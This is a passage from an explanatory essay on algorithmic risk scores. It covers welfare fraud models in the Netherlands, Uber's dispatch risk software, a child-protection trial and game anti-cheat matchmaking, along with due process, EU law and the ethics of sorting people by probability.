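### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Unlike scores used to offer help, a welfare fraud score flags people for investigation. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used one to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some investigators visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes to check who lived there.

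Journalists at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that it used 315 facts about each person, including language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 percent better than picking people at random. If 10 of every 100 randomly chosen recipients had broken the rules, about 15 of every 100 chosen by the model would have done so, and the other 85 would be investigated despite having followed the rules.

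The journalists tested what drove the scores by making two copies of the records, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, and comparing the results. They repeated this with other traits. Being female, young or a parent raised a person's score, as did speaking poor Dutch. The journalists could not check whether these groups also broke the rules more often, because the city did not give them outcomes by group. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and said it had found bias that it could not remove.

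Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model whose workings people can inspect. It used only 15 facts about each application, none of them gender or ethnicity. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the model.

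In a first test that did not affect applicants, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. The city then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, which removed much of the difference. From June to August 2023, it used the corrected model on real applications. The model was then more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-citizens, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a problem hardly changed. In November 2023, the city shelved the project.

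The extra investigations have a likely explanation. More than half of the past cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the wider population. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half the training cases were worth investigating and only 7 percent of real applicants were, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a real chance of

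(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096 to 1

or about 9 percent. A higher threshold could have fixed that, as the journalists point out, but they found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

An agency that judges its system by the money it recovers can count false accusations as successes. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority had to prove that its risk-scoring system was efficient, which gave it a reason to seize money whether or not the accusations were true. Braun and colleagues caution that it is still unclear how much the model contributed, since it was only one of the ways officials chose parents to investigate. The authority abandoned the model after the scandal.

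### Uber's late-night trips

Uber's Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD) software evaluates possible pairings of driver and passenger to make sexual assault and misconduct less likely. If a new passenger asks for a late-night ride from an area full of bars, for example, it may favor experienced drivers with good feedback from similar trips. Uber says the software does not label any driver high risk.

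Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, writes in *Uber's record on safety is clear* that S-RAD has cut the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct by 10 percent, but can't reliably predict whether a particular trip will end in an incident. Both claims can be true. The most serious incidents occur on about one trip in 5 million, so even a trip with 100 times the usual risk would have only a 1 in 50,000 chance of one. But Uber received about 400,000 reports of some kind of assault or misconduct from 6.3 billion US trips between 2017 and 2022. If S-RAD lowered that average rate by a tenth, Uber would receive over 6,000 fewer reports a year.

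Nilles was responding to an article, prompted by one of the lawsuits over assaults, that accused Uber of ignoring the problem. Critics ask why a company that can estimate a trip's risk still lets risky trips go ahead. Nilles answers that blocking every late-night request from a bar would strand people, some of whom would drive drunk or walk home in danger. That is a good argument against blocking trips, but it doesn't rule out milder measures, such as warning passengers or letting them wait for another driver.

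The 10 percent figure also comes from a company defending itself in court, and Nilles does not explain how Uber calculated it. Reports of serious sexual assault fell by 44 percent from 2017 to 2022, so other changes clearly contributed too. Uber could isolate S-RAD's effect by switching it on for randomly chosen areas and nights and publishing the results. Uber appears to still use the software, since it states on its *Our commitment to safety* page that matching may take extra signals into account in certain situations.

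### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that a risk score can help comes from a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Child protection workers there meet in teams of about five to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes per family and investigate about 30 percent of reports. The trial tested a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. Children who scored 1 had a less than 0.5 percent chance of placement, and those who scored 20 had a 48 percent chance.

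The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The team could see the scores only for randomly chosen households. Workers did not have to look at the scores or follow them, but they wrote them down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they were available. The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which did not depend on whom the agency chose to investigate.

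Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17), a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was narrowly significant (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 percent, although this comparison was not planned in advance.

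The workers achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. The score summarized a family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the workers had just heard. Their notes suggest that the summary saved them effort and let them think about what had changed in the family. The researchers also estimated that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done if it had made the decisions alone.

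The scoring tool may also have reduced racial bias. In the group without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. In the group with it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so these figures are rough. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in harm disparities between groups, but after the researchers corrected a calculation error, the reduction was not statistically significant.

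The trial took place in one mostly white county whose workers had training and time to discuss each case, so the result may not hold in an overstretched agency. The county extended the tool to all new reports when the trial ended.

### Is the alternative any better?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a general case against such scores. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The paper argues that these systems do not deliver the accuracy, efficiency and fairness that developers promise. It examines eight consequential examples and concludes that the same objections apply to all of them and that redesign would not easily remove them.

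Several of the objections fit the cases above. Good predictions need not lead to good decisions, as in Chicago. Developers often predict a stand-in for what they care about. Even the Colorado tool predicts foster care, which the agency helps to decide, rather than maltreatment. Amsterdam's training cases did not resemble its real applicants, and a correction for one group left or created unfairness for others. Wang and colleagues add that people may learn to game a score, and that letting them contest it uses up some of the time and money the score was supposed to save. Coston and Kawakami (2022) similarly urge agencies to ask, before they build anything, whether the predicted outcome is the right one for the decision (*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*).

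Wang and colleagues also argue that many social outcomes are inherently hard to predict. Rotterdam's model supports this claim, but Wisconsin's is a partial exception because its scores ranked pupils fairly well. Perdomo and colleagues attribute that mostly to inequality between schools, which a state can identify without scoring any child.

Defenders of risk scores reply that officials have to choose somehow, and that officials' own judgment is often biased and inconsistent. The Colorado workers who had no scores investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children with the same risk. Grimon and Mills also calculated that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. In Amsterdam, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and the city admitted that its staff's judgments about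 which cases to investigate could be subjective.

These failings justify testing a score against human judgment, but they don't show that the score will do better. A model trained on caseworkers' decisions can learn their biases, and Smart Check found problems at about the same rate as the caseworkers it replaced. Wang and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, and the Colorado trial shows that it can be met. Chicago's police, by contrast, scored hundreds of thousands of people with versions of a risk score that nobody had evaluated.

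The evidence required of a risk score should depend on what happens to people it flags by mistake. Saunders and colleagues point out that false positives matter little when the response is cheap and harmless, but a great deal when it is invasive. A man whom READI wrongly judged to be in danger was offered a job, whereas being wrongly included on Chicago's police list could bring officers to a man's door and put his name among the suspects after the next shooting.

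## What notice, reasons and appeal are people owed?

People whom software has put in the wrong group usually have to find out about the mistake, learn the reason for it, and reach someone who can change the result. Lawyers call the protections that make this possible due process. They are notice of the decision, reasons for it, a chance to answer, an independent decision-maker, and correction of mistakes. In the United States, the Constitution requires due process when government takes away a person's life, liberty or property. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court held that courts should decide how much process is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, how much an extra step would reduce the risk of error, and what that step would cost the government.

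Private companies fall outside that rule. Crawford and Schultz (2013), in *Big Data and Due Process*, argue that people whom companies judge by their data, often in secret, should have similar rights. They give the example of the American retailer Target, which worked out from purchases which customers were probably pregnant and sent them advertising. Target never collected that fact from anyone, so privacy rules would never have made it ask permission. Crawford and Schultz call this a predictive privacy harm, which can arise whether the guess is right or wrong. A player whom software labels a probable cheater is in a similar position, because the player never supplied the label and may not know it exists.

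### How automation strains each element

Government agencies have acted on computer decisions without telling the people concerned. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how the American No Fly program classed people as terrorists without notice, and how people wrongly labeled as owing child support lost court cases they had never heard about. Commercial sorting can be even harder to notice. Crawford and Schultz point to lenders that use predictions of creditworthiness to choose who sees their advertisements. People with low predictions never see the offer, so they receive no refusal that they could question.

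The reasons for a decision can also be impossible to reconstruct. Citron found that automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Programmers also changed rules when they translated them into code, so an official who quoted the written rule might unknowingly give a claimant the wrong reason.

A hearing does little good if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. An expert could explain how the system goes wrong, but Citron expected the Mathews test to rule out the expense. Suppose a $50,000 study would show that the software had wrongly cost one claimant in ten $3,000. The study would be worth an average of $300 to each claimant, which is too little to justify it in any single hearing. If 1,000 claimants depend on the same software, the study would be worth $300,000. The Mathews test leaves out this total because it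 is applied to one case at a time.

Citron therefore proposed replacing part of the dispute process between claimants and agencies with systematic quality control of the software. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) want regulators to test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness, and individuals to be able to challenge a score that miscategorizes them. Testing can find an error that affects thousands of people, but it may miss a fact that only one person knows, such as who was using an account on a particular night.

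Due process also separates the people who write rules from the people who judge cases, as Crawford and Schultz note. A game company typically writes the rules, builds the detector, holds the evidence and decides the appeal. Its staff may be fair, but to grant an appeal they would have to find fault with their colleagues' work.

Correcting a mistake can require more than changing one record. In Valve's patented design, for example, a model learns from past bans, so a wrongful ban that nobody reverses would train it to flag similar players.

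### Call of Duty, from rumor to notice

According to Destructoid, Call of Duty players complained for years that the game had secretly put them in lobbies with cheaters. TechPowerUp reported, however, that Infinity Ward, one of the studios behind the series, had banned some 70,000 players and then said on Twitter that it would match suspected cheaters with one another. According to GameSkinny's *What Does Limited Matchmaking Mean in MW3?*, Modern Warfare 3 also showed a message to players under investigation. But players had little official information about what led to a placement, how many people it affected, or whether friends could bring them into the pool.

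Activision answered some of these questions in its March 2025 account of Limited Matchmaking. In September 2025, it announced in-game notices for flagged players and for parties that included one, because players who had only joined a flagged friend were assuming that the software had flagged them. The notice is a nearly complete remedy for those players, who make up most of the pool, because they can leave the party.

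The notices may not have carried over to the next game. Gameland, a game guide site, says that Black Ops 7 has no in-game warning and that players have to look up their status on Activision's website. The page there shows that their account is in Limited Matchmaking, barred from ranked matches, or both, "due to suspicious activity", without specifying the activity. Activision says that leaving Limited Matchmaking does not mean it has cleared the account, so a player who gets out doesn't learn whether the suspicion was a mistake.

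Activision tells players much more when their PC fails a security check. In June 2026, it said these players see a message about the failure, and it named the two security features they must turn on to leave the separate pool. It can be this open because the requirement is public and a player who meets it has done what the company wants. Players with faulty firmware still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

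### Who can appeal

Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy* allows appeals only against permanent bans.

| Treatment | How long it can last | Can the player appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Matchmaking | No stated limit, and it can recur | No |
| Temporary ban | Depends on the offense | No |
| Ranked play restriction | From the rest of a season to permanent | No |
| Hardware ban | Varies | No |
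| Permanent account ban | Permanent, and can cover future games | Yes |

Activision says it will lift a permanent ban only if it finds that the offense happened because someone hacked the account. Players have 750 characters to make their case and usually get an answer within eight hours. The answer gives only the outcome, and it is final. A player who says the detector made a mistake, rather than that the account was hacked, has no ground for appeal.

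Yet detectors make such mistakes, and Activision has reversed bans because of them. In September 2026, the company quickly lifted a ban on FormaL, a professional player, after his team complained on social media. It said that two detections had overlapped in an unusual way during a beta test. Parreno (2026), in *RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*, asked whether someone without an audience would have had the same result. Parreno also reported that the anti-cheat team had never before admitted a false ban, but Activision had earlier restored some legitimate players' accounts after outsiders found a way to get them banned.

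Other companies also correct mistakes in bulk. Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error*, reported that an update on November 18 wrongly banned about 1,000 players, and that the studio, Respawn, disabled the faulty detection. Such correction works when the same error affects many people at once, because the company can see the sudden rise in bans. It is much less likely to help one person with an unusual computer.

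Some players have gone to court instead. PC Gamer's *For COD's sake* reports that Activision permanently banned a player called b00lin after he had played 36 hours of a beta test. The company told him that he had used unauthorized software, but refused to name it for security reasons. He first sued for money in the British courts and won because Activision did not respond. Activision paid but kept the ban, saying that the court had not ordered its removal. He then sued to have the ban lifted. Activision's lawyers produced no concrete evidence of cheating, and the judge ruled that the company had broken its contract and must lift the ban. The process took 763 days. The account comes from the player, as Activision did not comment.

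*Battlefield 6 Player Sues EA for Allegedly Wrongfully Banning Their Account* (Co, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a Brazilian judge had partly granted a similar claim against the publisher Electronic Arts. The player said the reply to his appeal consisted of three dots. A ruling like this shows that the company failed to justify what it did, not that the player was innocent.

An appeal process can be simple. Under Netflix's *Games Moderation Appeals*, players give their name in the game, the date and type of the penalty, and why they think it should be reversed. Moderators usually review the evidence within three business days, and players can appeal each penalty once. Unlike Activision's rules, Netflix's let players argue that the moderators were wrong.

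### Does secrecy stop cheats?

Companies say that explaining a flag would help people who make cheating software. Suppose a cheat has eight features and the detector catches one. A maker who can see only whether a test account gets flagged can switch on half the features at a time and find the detected one in three rounds. That takes three days if notices arrive the same day, and six weeks if they arrive two weeks late. So even a notice without an explanation can help the maker, and delaying it has some value.

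The risk depends on what the company reveals.

| What the player learns | Use to an innocent player | Use to a cheat maker |
|---|---|---|
| The account is in a separate pool | Can stop guessing and avoid bringing friends in | Learns that something in the test version raised an alarm |
| The rule the software thinks the player broke | Can check for a hacked account or a banned program | Has fewer features to test |
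| The match or program in question | Can offer a specific answer | May identify the feature at once |
| How the detector works | Little without expert help | Can design around it |

The argument for secrecy is strong in the last row of the table and weak in the first. Players in Limited Matchmaking may earn no progress and are matched with other suspects, so a cheat maker with several test accounts can tell which ones are restricted without a notice. An ordinary player with one account has nothing to compare it with. Hiding the restriction therefore confuses innocent players more than it misleads professional cheat makers, which may be why Activision now discloses it.

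The middle rows are harder. b00lin argued that he was asking only for facts a real cheater would already know, such as the name of the program. This argument is persuasive for someone accused of running one program, but less so for a maker who sells several cheats, because the name would show which one the detector had caught.

Secrecy can also harm detection itself. Insider Gaming's *Exploit Reveals RICOCHET Anti-Cheat has Falsely Banned Thousands of Players* reported that outsiders had discovered text that triggered the software and sent it to innocent players to get them banned. The victims could not know what had set off the detector. Activision said that the problem affected only a small number of accounts. Publishing the flaw before fixing it would have invited more abuse, but a company can explain it afterward. Activision did roughly this in FormaL's case, when it described the kind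 of error without revealing how either detection worked.

A company could also show the evidence to an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality, who could check whether a program named in the log really was a cheat and tell the player only the conclusion. Courts may require companies to disclose evidence anyway. The American law firm Fenwick expects people who sue game companies to demand records of how detectors work and internal discussions of false positives.

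### Do explanations and appeals change anything?

The best evidence from games comes from Riot's Tribunal. *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behaviour?* (Maher, *Nature*, 2016) reports that when Riot told punished players only what kind of conduct they were punished for, 50 percent avoided another punishment for three months. When Riot sent a card with the Tribunal's judgment and the chats and actions behind it, 65 percent did. The figures are Riot's own, and other changes at the time could account for part of the difference.

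*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators, so giving reasons need not take much of moderators' time. But moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for people who seemed likely to improve.

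In a companion survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, 37 percent did not understand why. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair. Some who had not received one may have kept breaking a rule because they did not know about it. Activision suspects that players who buy devices that automate their aim may also not know they are breaking a rule, since ordinary shops sell the devices. It issued warnings before it began banning players. In June 2026, Activision said that nearly two-thirds of the players it had temporarily banned for using these devices came back without them. It did not compare them with players banned without a warning, so we cannot tell from the figure how much the warnings contributed.

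The evidence for appeals is weaker. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment that compared several ways of appealing an automated moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal processes made people think the decision fairer or the system more trustworthy. In their appeals, participants contested the decision and also objected to automation and inconsistent enforcement, which a ruling on one case can't settle.

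The experiment is a reason not to expect an appeal button to make players happy. It did not test whether appeals correct errors, which is their main purpose, so it is a poor reason to drop them.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human involvement, give their side and contest the decision.

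In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another act on it. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply inside one company, where a human reviewer who approves nearly every flag may add little to the machine's decision.

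In February 2025, the court ruled on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not be. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

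The toy cheating model described earlier shows how such an explanation could work. A player with a new account and six reports per 100 matches had an estimated 17 percent chance of cheating. If the threshold is 10 percent, the company could tell the player that four reports would have put the estimate below it, at about 8 percent. This helps the player and reveals only a little of the formula. But someone with enough such answers could reconstruct the rest, so the number of questions a person may ask also matters.

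According to the law firm Finnegan, the court has also confirmed that people can be entitled to compensation when a company unjustifiably refuses their request for personal data, though companies may reject requests they can prove are abusive. Other rules may become looser. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

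Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services that store users' content to give a clear statement of reasons when they restrict content or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must cover the facts, any use of automation, the rule applied and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty also applies when they make content less visible, and the law's preamble mentions shadow banning. Larger online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and may not decide complaints solely by automated means. Users can then go to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform.

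The case of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, shows how these laws can work together. X reduced the visibility of his account after its software wrongly associated a post with child sexual exploitation. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had not given him a proper statement of reasons, and that a term letting X restrict accounts almost at will was unfair to consumers. In a separate judgment, the court held that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account professionally, and that X had to explain it under the GDPR.

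In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not properly let users explain themselves or supply evidence when they appealed.

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the conduct, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Under the Commission's guidelines of that month, private companies can break the rule as well as governments. One example in the guidelines is a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from characteristics with no apparent bearing on it, such as a spouse's nationality. Evaluating people for a specific, lawful purpose remains legal.

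### Secret scores in American courts

American courts have ruled differently on scores with secret formulas, depending on what the person could check and what the score decided. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score from a tool called COMPAS at sentencing, even though the tool's maker kept the formula secret. Eric Loomis could check the answers and records about him that went into the score. The court held that the score must not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits.

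Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test scores, and could dismiss teachers with poor results. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the calculation. The district had also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores. It later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

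Both cases rest on constitutional limits on government, so an American player who objects to a secret matchmaking score has to rely on other law. That could be contract or consumer protection law, though the company usually writes the contract.

### What reaches a game lobby

Article 22 probably does not cover the choice of opponents for a half-hour match. Software alone makes that choice, but an unpleasant match is unlikely to count as a significant effect. Weeks in a separate pool are more likely to count, and a permanent ban from games someone has paid for is more likely still. By the reasoning in the Dutch ruling, a professional player or streamer would have a better claim than someone who plays on weekends. Even where Article 22 does not apply, European players can generally ask for the personal data a company holds about them, which should include a score attached to their account.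 The company can withhold some of this data to protect other people's rights or trade secrets.

Whether the DSA requires a statement of reasons depends on what the player did. A company may owe one if it suspends someone for the name they chose, a map they published or a message it stores. A flag for suspicious aiming doesn't fit the law easily, because the company is objecting to how the person plays, not to content they supplied. ARC Raiders' scale fits even less well, since the rules allow players to attack each other. The duties on public platforms are also harder to apply to text chat inside a match, which resembles private messaging more than publication.

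The social scoring ban is unlikely to affect ordinary matchmaking. A game that chooses opponents based on players' conduct in its own matches is using the data in the context it came from, and the consequences are mild. A publisher that sold its behavior scores to lenders or employers would be much more likely to break the law.

Contract and consumer law have so far helped players more than laws written for algorithms. b00lin won because Activision could not prove he had broken the terms it relied on. The Dutch court also used consumer law against X. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision, but they mostly help people who know something has happened and are willing to sue.

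### More at stake, more owed

American courts have long accepted that different decisions call for different procedures. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because a person wrongly deprived of them might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterward, because those benefits did not depend on financial need and the court thought medical evidence was less open to error than the evidence used in welfare decisions.

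A welfare agency might learn little from a home inspection if it announced the visit and its reasons a month ahead. That justifies delaying notice, but not withholding it permanently. After the inspection, the agency can tell the person why software selected them. Someone it investigates repeatedly without finding anything has a strong claim to know why.

A hearing after every round would make no sense for a sliding scale like the one in ARC Raiders, because each placement is short and later rounds change it. Players gain more from a public account of what counts and a general way to report errors, such as the earlier failure to separate attack from self-defense. When the company fixes an error in how it counts behavior, every player's score is corrected at once.

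Limited Matchmaking does more harm, and reviewing appeals would take less staff time than it might seem. If 1,500 accounts entered the pool in a week and every player appealed, ten-minute reviews would take 250 hours, or about six people working full time. If a fifth of the players, or 300, were innocent and reviewers freed half of them one week early, those players would spend a total of 150 fewer weeks in the pool. The benefit would be smaller if few flagged players were innocent, or if reviewers simply confirmed what the software found. A company could also set a deadline for either making a finding or returning the player to ordinary matches.

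A shorter penalty can partly make up for a missing appeal. Since April 2025, a first cheating offense in Fortnite has brought a one-year matchmaking ban instead of a lifetime one, according to Epic Games' *Where can I learn more about the changes to cheating offenses?*, so a wrongly banned player can eventually return. The company also lifted older lifetime bans that had lasted more than a year. Appeals against short penalties must be quick to be useful, since a three-day review takes up nearly half of a seven-day suspension. Short penalties can also add up, and three two-week spells in Limited Matchmaking, which can't be appealed, last as long as a six-week ban.

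Hardware bans are an example of a procedure that does not match the harm. Activision warns in its policy that a secondhand device may still carry its previous owner's ban, but it gives the buyer no appeal, even though they may be unable to play online on an expensive machine. These cases would often be easy to decide, because a receipt might show when the device was sold.

Publishing totals can help with oversight but does little for individuals. Kicevski (2026), in *The First Descendant Issues 580 Matchmaking Penalties in Latest Crackdown*, reported that the shooter game's operator had penalized 580 users for uncooperative play in the week to November 26. Outsiders can use such counts to notice a sudden change, but they would learn more if the company also published how many players appealed and how many penalties it reversed.

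Reversing a wrong decision does not undo all the harm it caused. Activision could restore b00lin's account, but during the ban his Steam profile carried a public mark that other players took as proof of cheating. One of them used it to accuse him in Counter-Strike, a different company's game. When strangers can see a label, there is a stronger case for letting the person respond before it takes effect. A company that wants to act immediately could restrict the account but wait until any appeal is over before adding the public mark.

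## When is it wrong to sort people, even accurately?

Some objections to sorting would remain even if the software never made a mistake. A record is accurate if the person did what it lists, but a calibrated score is accurate only on average. Of the people who score 0.3, 70 percent never do what the software predicts, so a company that moves them all into a separate pool will move mostly innocent people, even though the scores are accurate in this sense.

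### Judging people by probabilities

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended such judgments in a book on profiling. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he points out that insurers set drivers' rates by generalizing, and that most people accept this. He also argues that judging someone on direct evidence involves generalizing too. If a player has attacked strangers in 40 of the last 100 rounds, software that expects another attack is generalizing from those rounds to the next one. It could avoid this only by waiting for the next attack, when it would be too late to choose different opponents.

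Even scholars who worried about classification have accepted much of this. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of Schauer's book, recalls that the civil libertarians Tussman and tenBroek were most troubled by categories broad enough to include innocent people. Yet they objected to a classification only when the evidence did not support it or the law forbade its basis.

The usual reply to Schauer is that people have a right to be treated as individuals. Beeghly (2018) shows in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* how hard it is to say what that means. In one of her examples, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store expects a uniformed stranger to help her. The child judges the stranger entirely by apparent group membership, and she does nothing wrong.

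The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen avoids this problem with a narrower definition, which Beeghly examines. On his definition, treating someone as an individual means considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available. ARC Raiders may have failed this test until May 2026, because its matchmaking score treated self-defense like starting a fight. Soon after Embark disclosed that it matches players by conduct, design lead Virgil Watkins said that the studio could track who shot first, according to PC Gamer's *Embark dispels myths about Arc Raiders' aggression-based matchmaking*. The score may have accurately measured how often cautious players fought, but it left out who started the fights, a relevant fact that Embark could have used.

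Under this definition, a company can treat people more individually by watching them more closely. Valve's patented model, which uses where people log in and how much they spend, comes closer to using all relevant information than a score based only on matches, but many players would presumably prefer the cruder score. Beeghly raises a different problem with the example of a man raised in a closed sect, who may have no information about gay people except the slurs he learned there. He could satisfy the definition while thinking the worst of gay protesters he sees from a bus, but Beeghly holds that he still wrongs them.

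Eidelson's account in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* is based on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. Respecting autonomy requires giving reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of the choices that have shaped someone's life, and leaving room in our predictions for them to choose differently. A statistical inference can meet both conditions, but an employer who rejects an applicant for an old conviction despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation does not meet the first.

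This affects how quickly a score should change. If the score is a slow moving average, someone who stopped attacking people ten rounds ago will still look like an attacker. That may be the best available prediction, since ten calm rounds are weak evidence of reform, and Eidelson asks only that a person's choices get reasonable weight. But Chicago's police risk scores did not change for almost two and a half years, so new choices had no effect on them during that time.

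Eidelson also holds that respect never requires ignoring relevant facts and can require considering more of them. Professors respond more readily to white men who seek them out as mentors, so an admissions committee that counts mentors without knowing applicants' race and sex will misjudge how much initiative they showed. A behavior score can be misleading in the same way if it leaves out the circumstances in which people acted.

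### Is conduct a fairer ground than identity?

In 1965, managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told employees not to serve troublemakers, and the employees refused anyone who looked gay. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out leaflets in protest. Beeghly interprets the protesters as asking Dewey's to turn people away only for what they had actually done. Sorting by conduct is attractive mainly for this reason. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion and political opinion, but does not list cheating or abuse.

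Nobody should have to give up a religion to receive equal treatment, but a game can fairly ask people to stop cheating. This explains the difference better than the common argument that conduct can change and race can't, because people can also change their religion and their politics. Playstyle differs from cheating because the rules of ARC Raiders allow players to attack each other. Attackers therefore have no duty to stop, and Embark needs a reason other than wrongdoing to match them differently.

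Sorting people by conduct can also sort them by identity. Suppose players insult others only in reply to racist abuse, and then only half the time. Players who sound Black to strangers receive such abuse in 20 percent of matches, and other players in 4 percent. The first group will insult someone in 10 percent of matches and the second in 2 percent. Software that moves anyone above 5 percent to a separate pool will move the whole first group and nobody else. It never records race, and every player it moves has insulted people.

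Disability can have a similar effect. Someone with Tourette syndrome may swear involuntarily in voice chat, and a classifier could count the words correctly. But Eidelson gives weight to conduct because it shows a person's choices, and involuntary words do not. Class can also affect ratings through facts that have little to do with play. Valve's patent lists how often a player has changed phone number or address, and people on low incomes may change both more often because they lose a phone contract or a lease. If these changes also predict cheating, an accurate model will rate poorer players as less trustworthy.

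*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) explains why using data to sort people might be wrong even when the data are correct. Its main example is a woman whose partner has beaten her. She is more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices risk accurately will charge her more, which adds a financial loss to the abuse. Hellman says the insurer compounds the injustice because it takes the injustice, or its immediate results, as a reason to act and so makes the harm worse. She considers this a reason against the higher price, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

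Hellman's argument is harder to accept when the decision-maker had no part in the original wrong. She considers an employer who turns down an applicant because the applicant's underfunded school didn't teach her the necessary skills. Hellman thinks the employer bears some responsibility, though less than the state. The employer could answer that it needs those skills, and that the burden of bad schools should not fall on whichever firm the applicant approaches. A game company has less of an excuse for holding insults against the players who were answering racist abuse, because the abuse happened in its own matches and the company could give less weight to provoked insults.

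### Can sorting demean people?

In an earlier book, from 2008, Hellman argued that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans them. She defined demeaning someone as expressing, from a position of power over them, that they deserve less concern and respect than others. Context and convention determine what a distinction expresses, so the decision-maker's intentions and the feelings of the people concerned are not decisive. A distinction is more likely to demean people if it separates out a group that was mistreated in the past.

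Watkins said that ARC Raiders makes no "value or moral judgments" about players. He called "aggression-based" matchmaking a bit of a misnomer, because the system looked only at whether someone fought other players at all. He conceded that this made it "a bit of a blunt instrument".

On Hellman's view, Watkins's word does not settle the matter, but the context mostly supports him. Attacking people is part of the game, nobody sees anyone else's score, and players at both ends of the scale get the same service. Names such as "Cheaters Pool" and "prisoner's island" do express a judgment. Embark Studios also makes a judgment about whose enjoyment needs protecting when it says it does not want dedicated fighters to "consistently steamroll" players who are less interested in fighting, even if this implies nothing about anyone's character.

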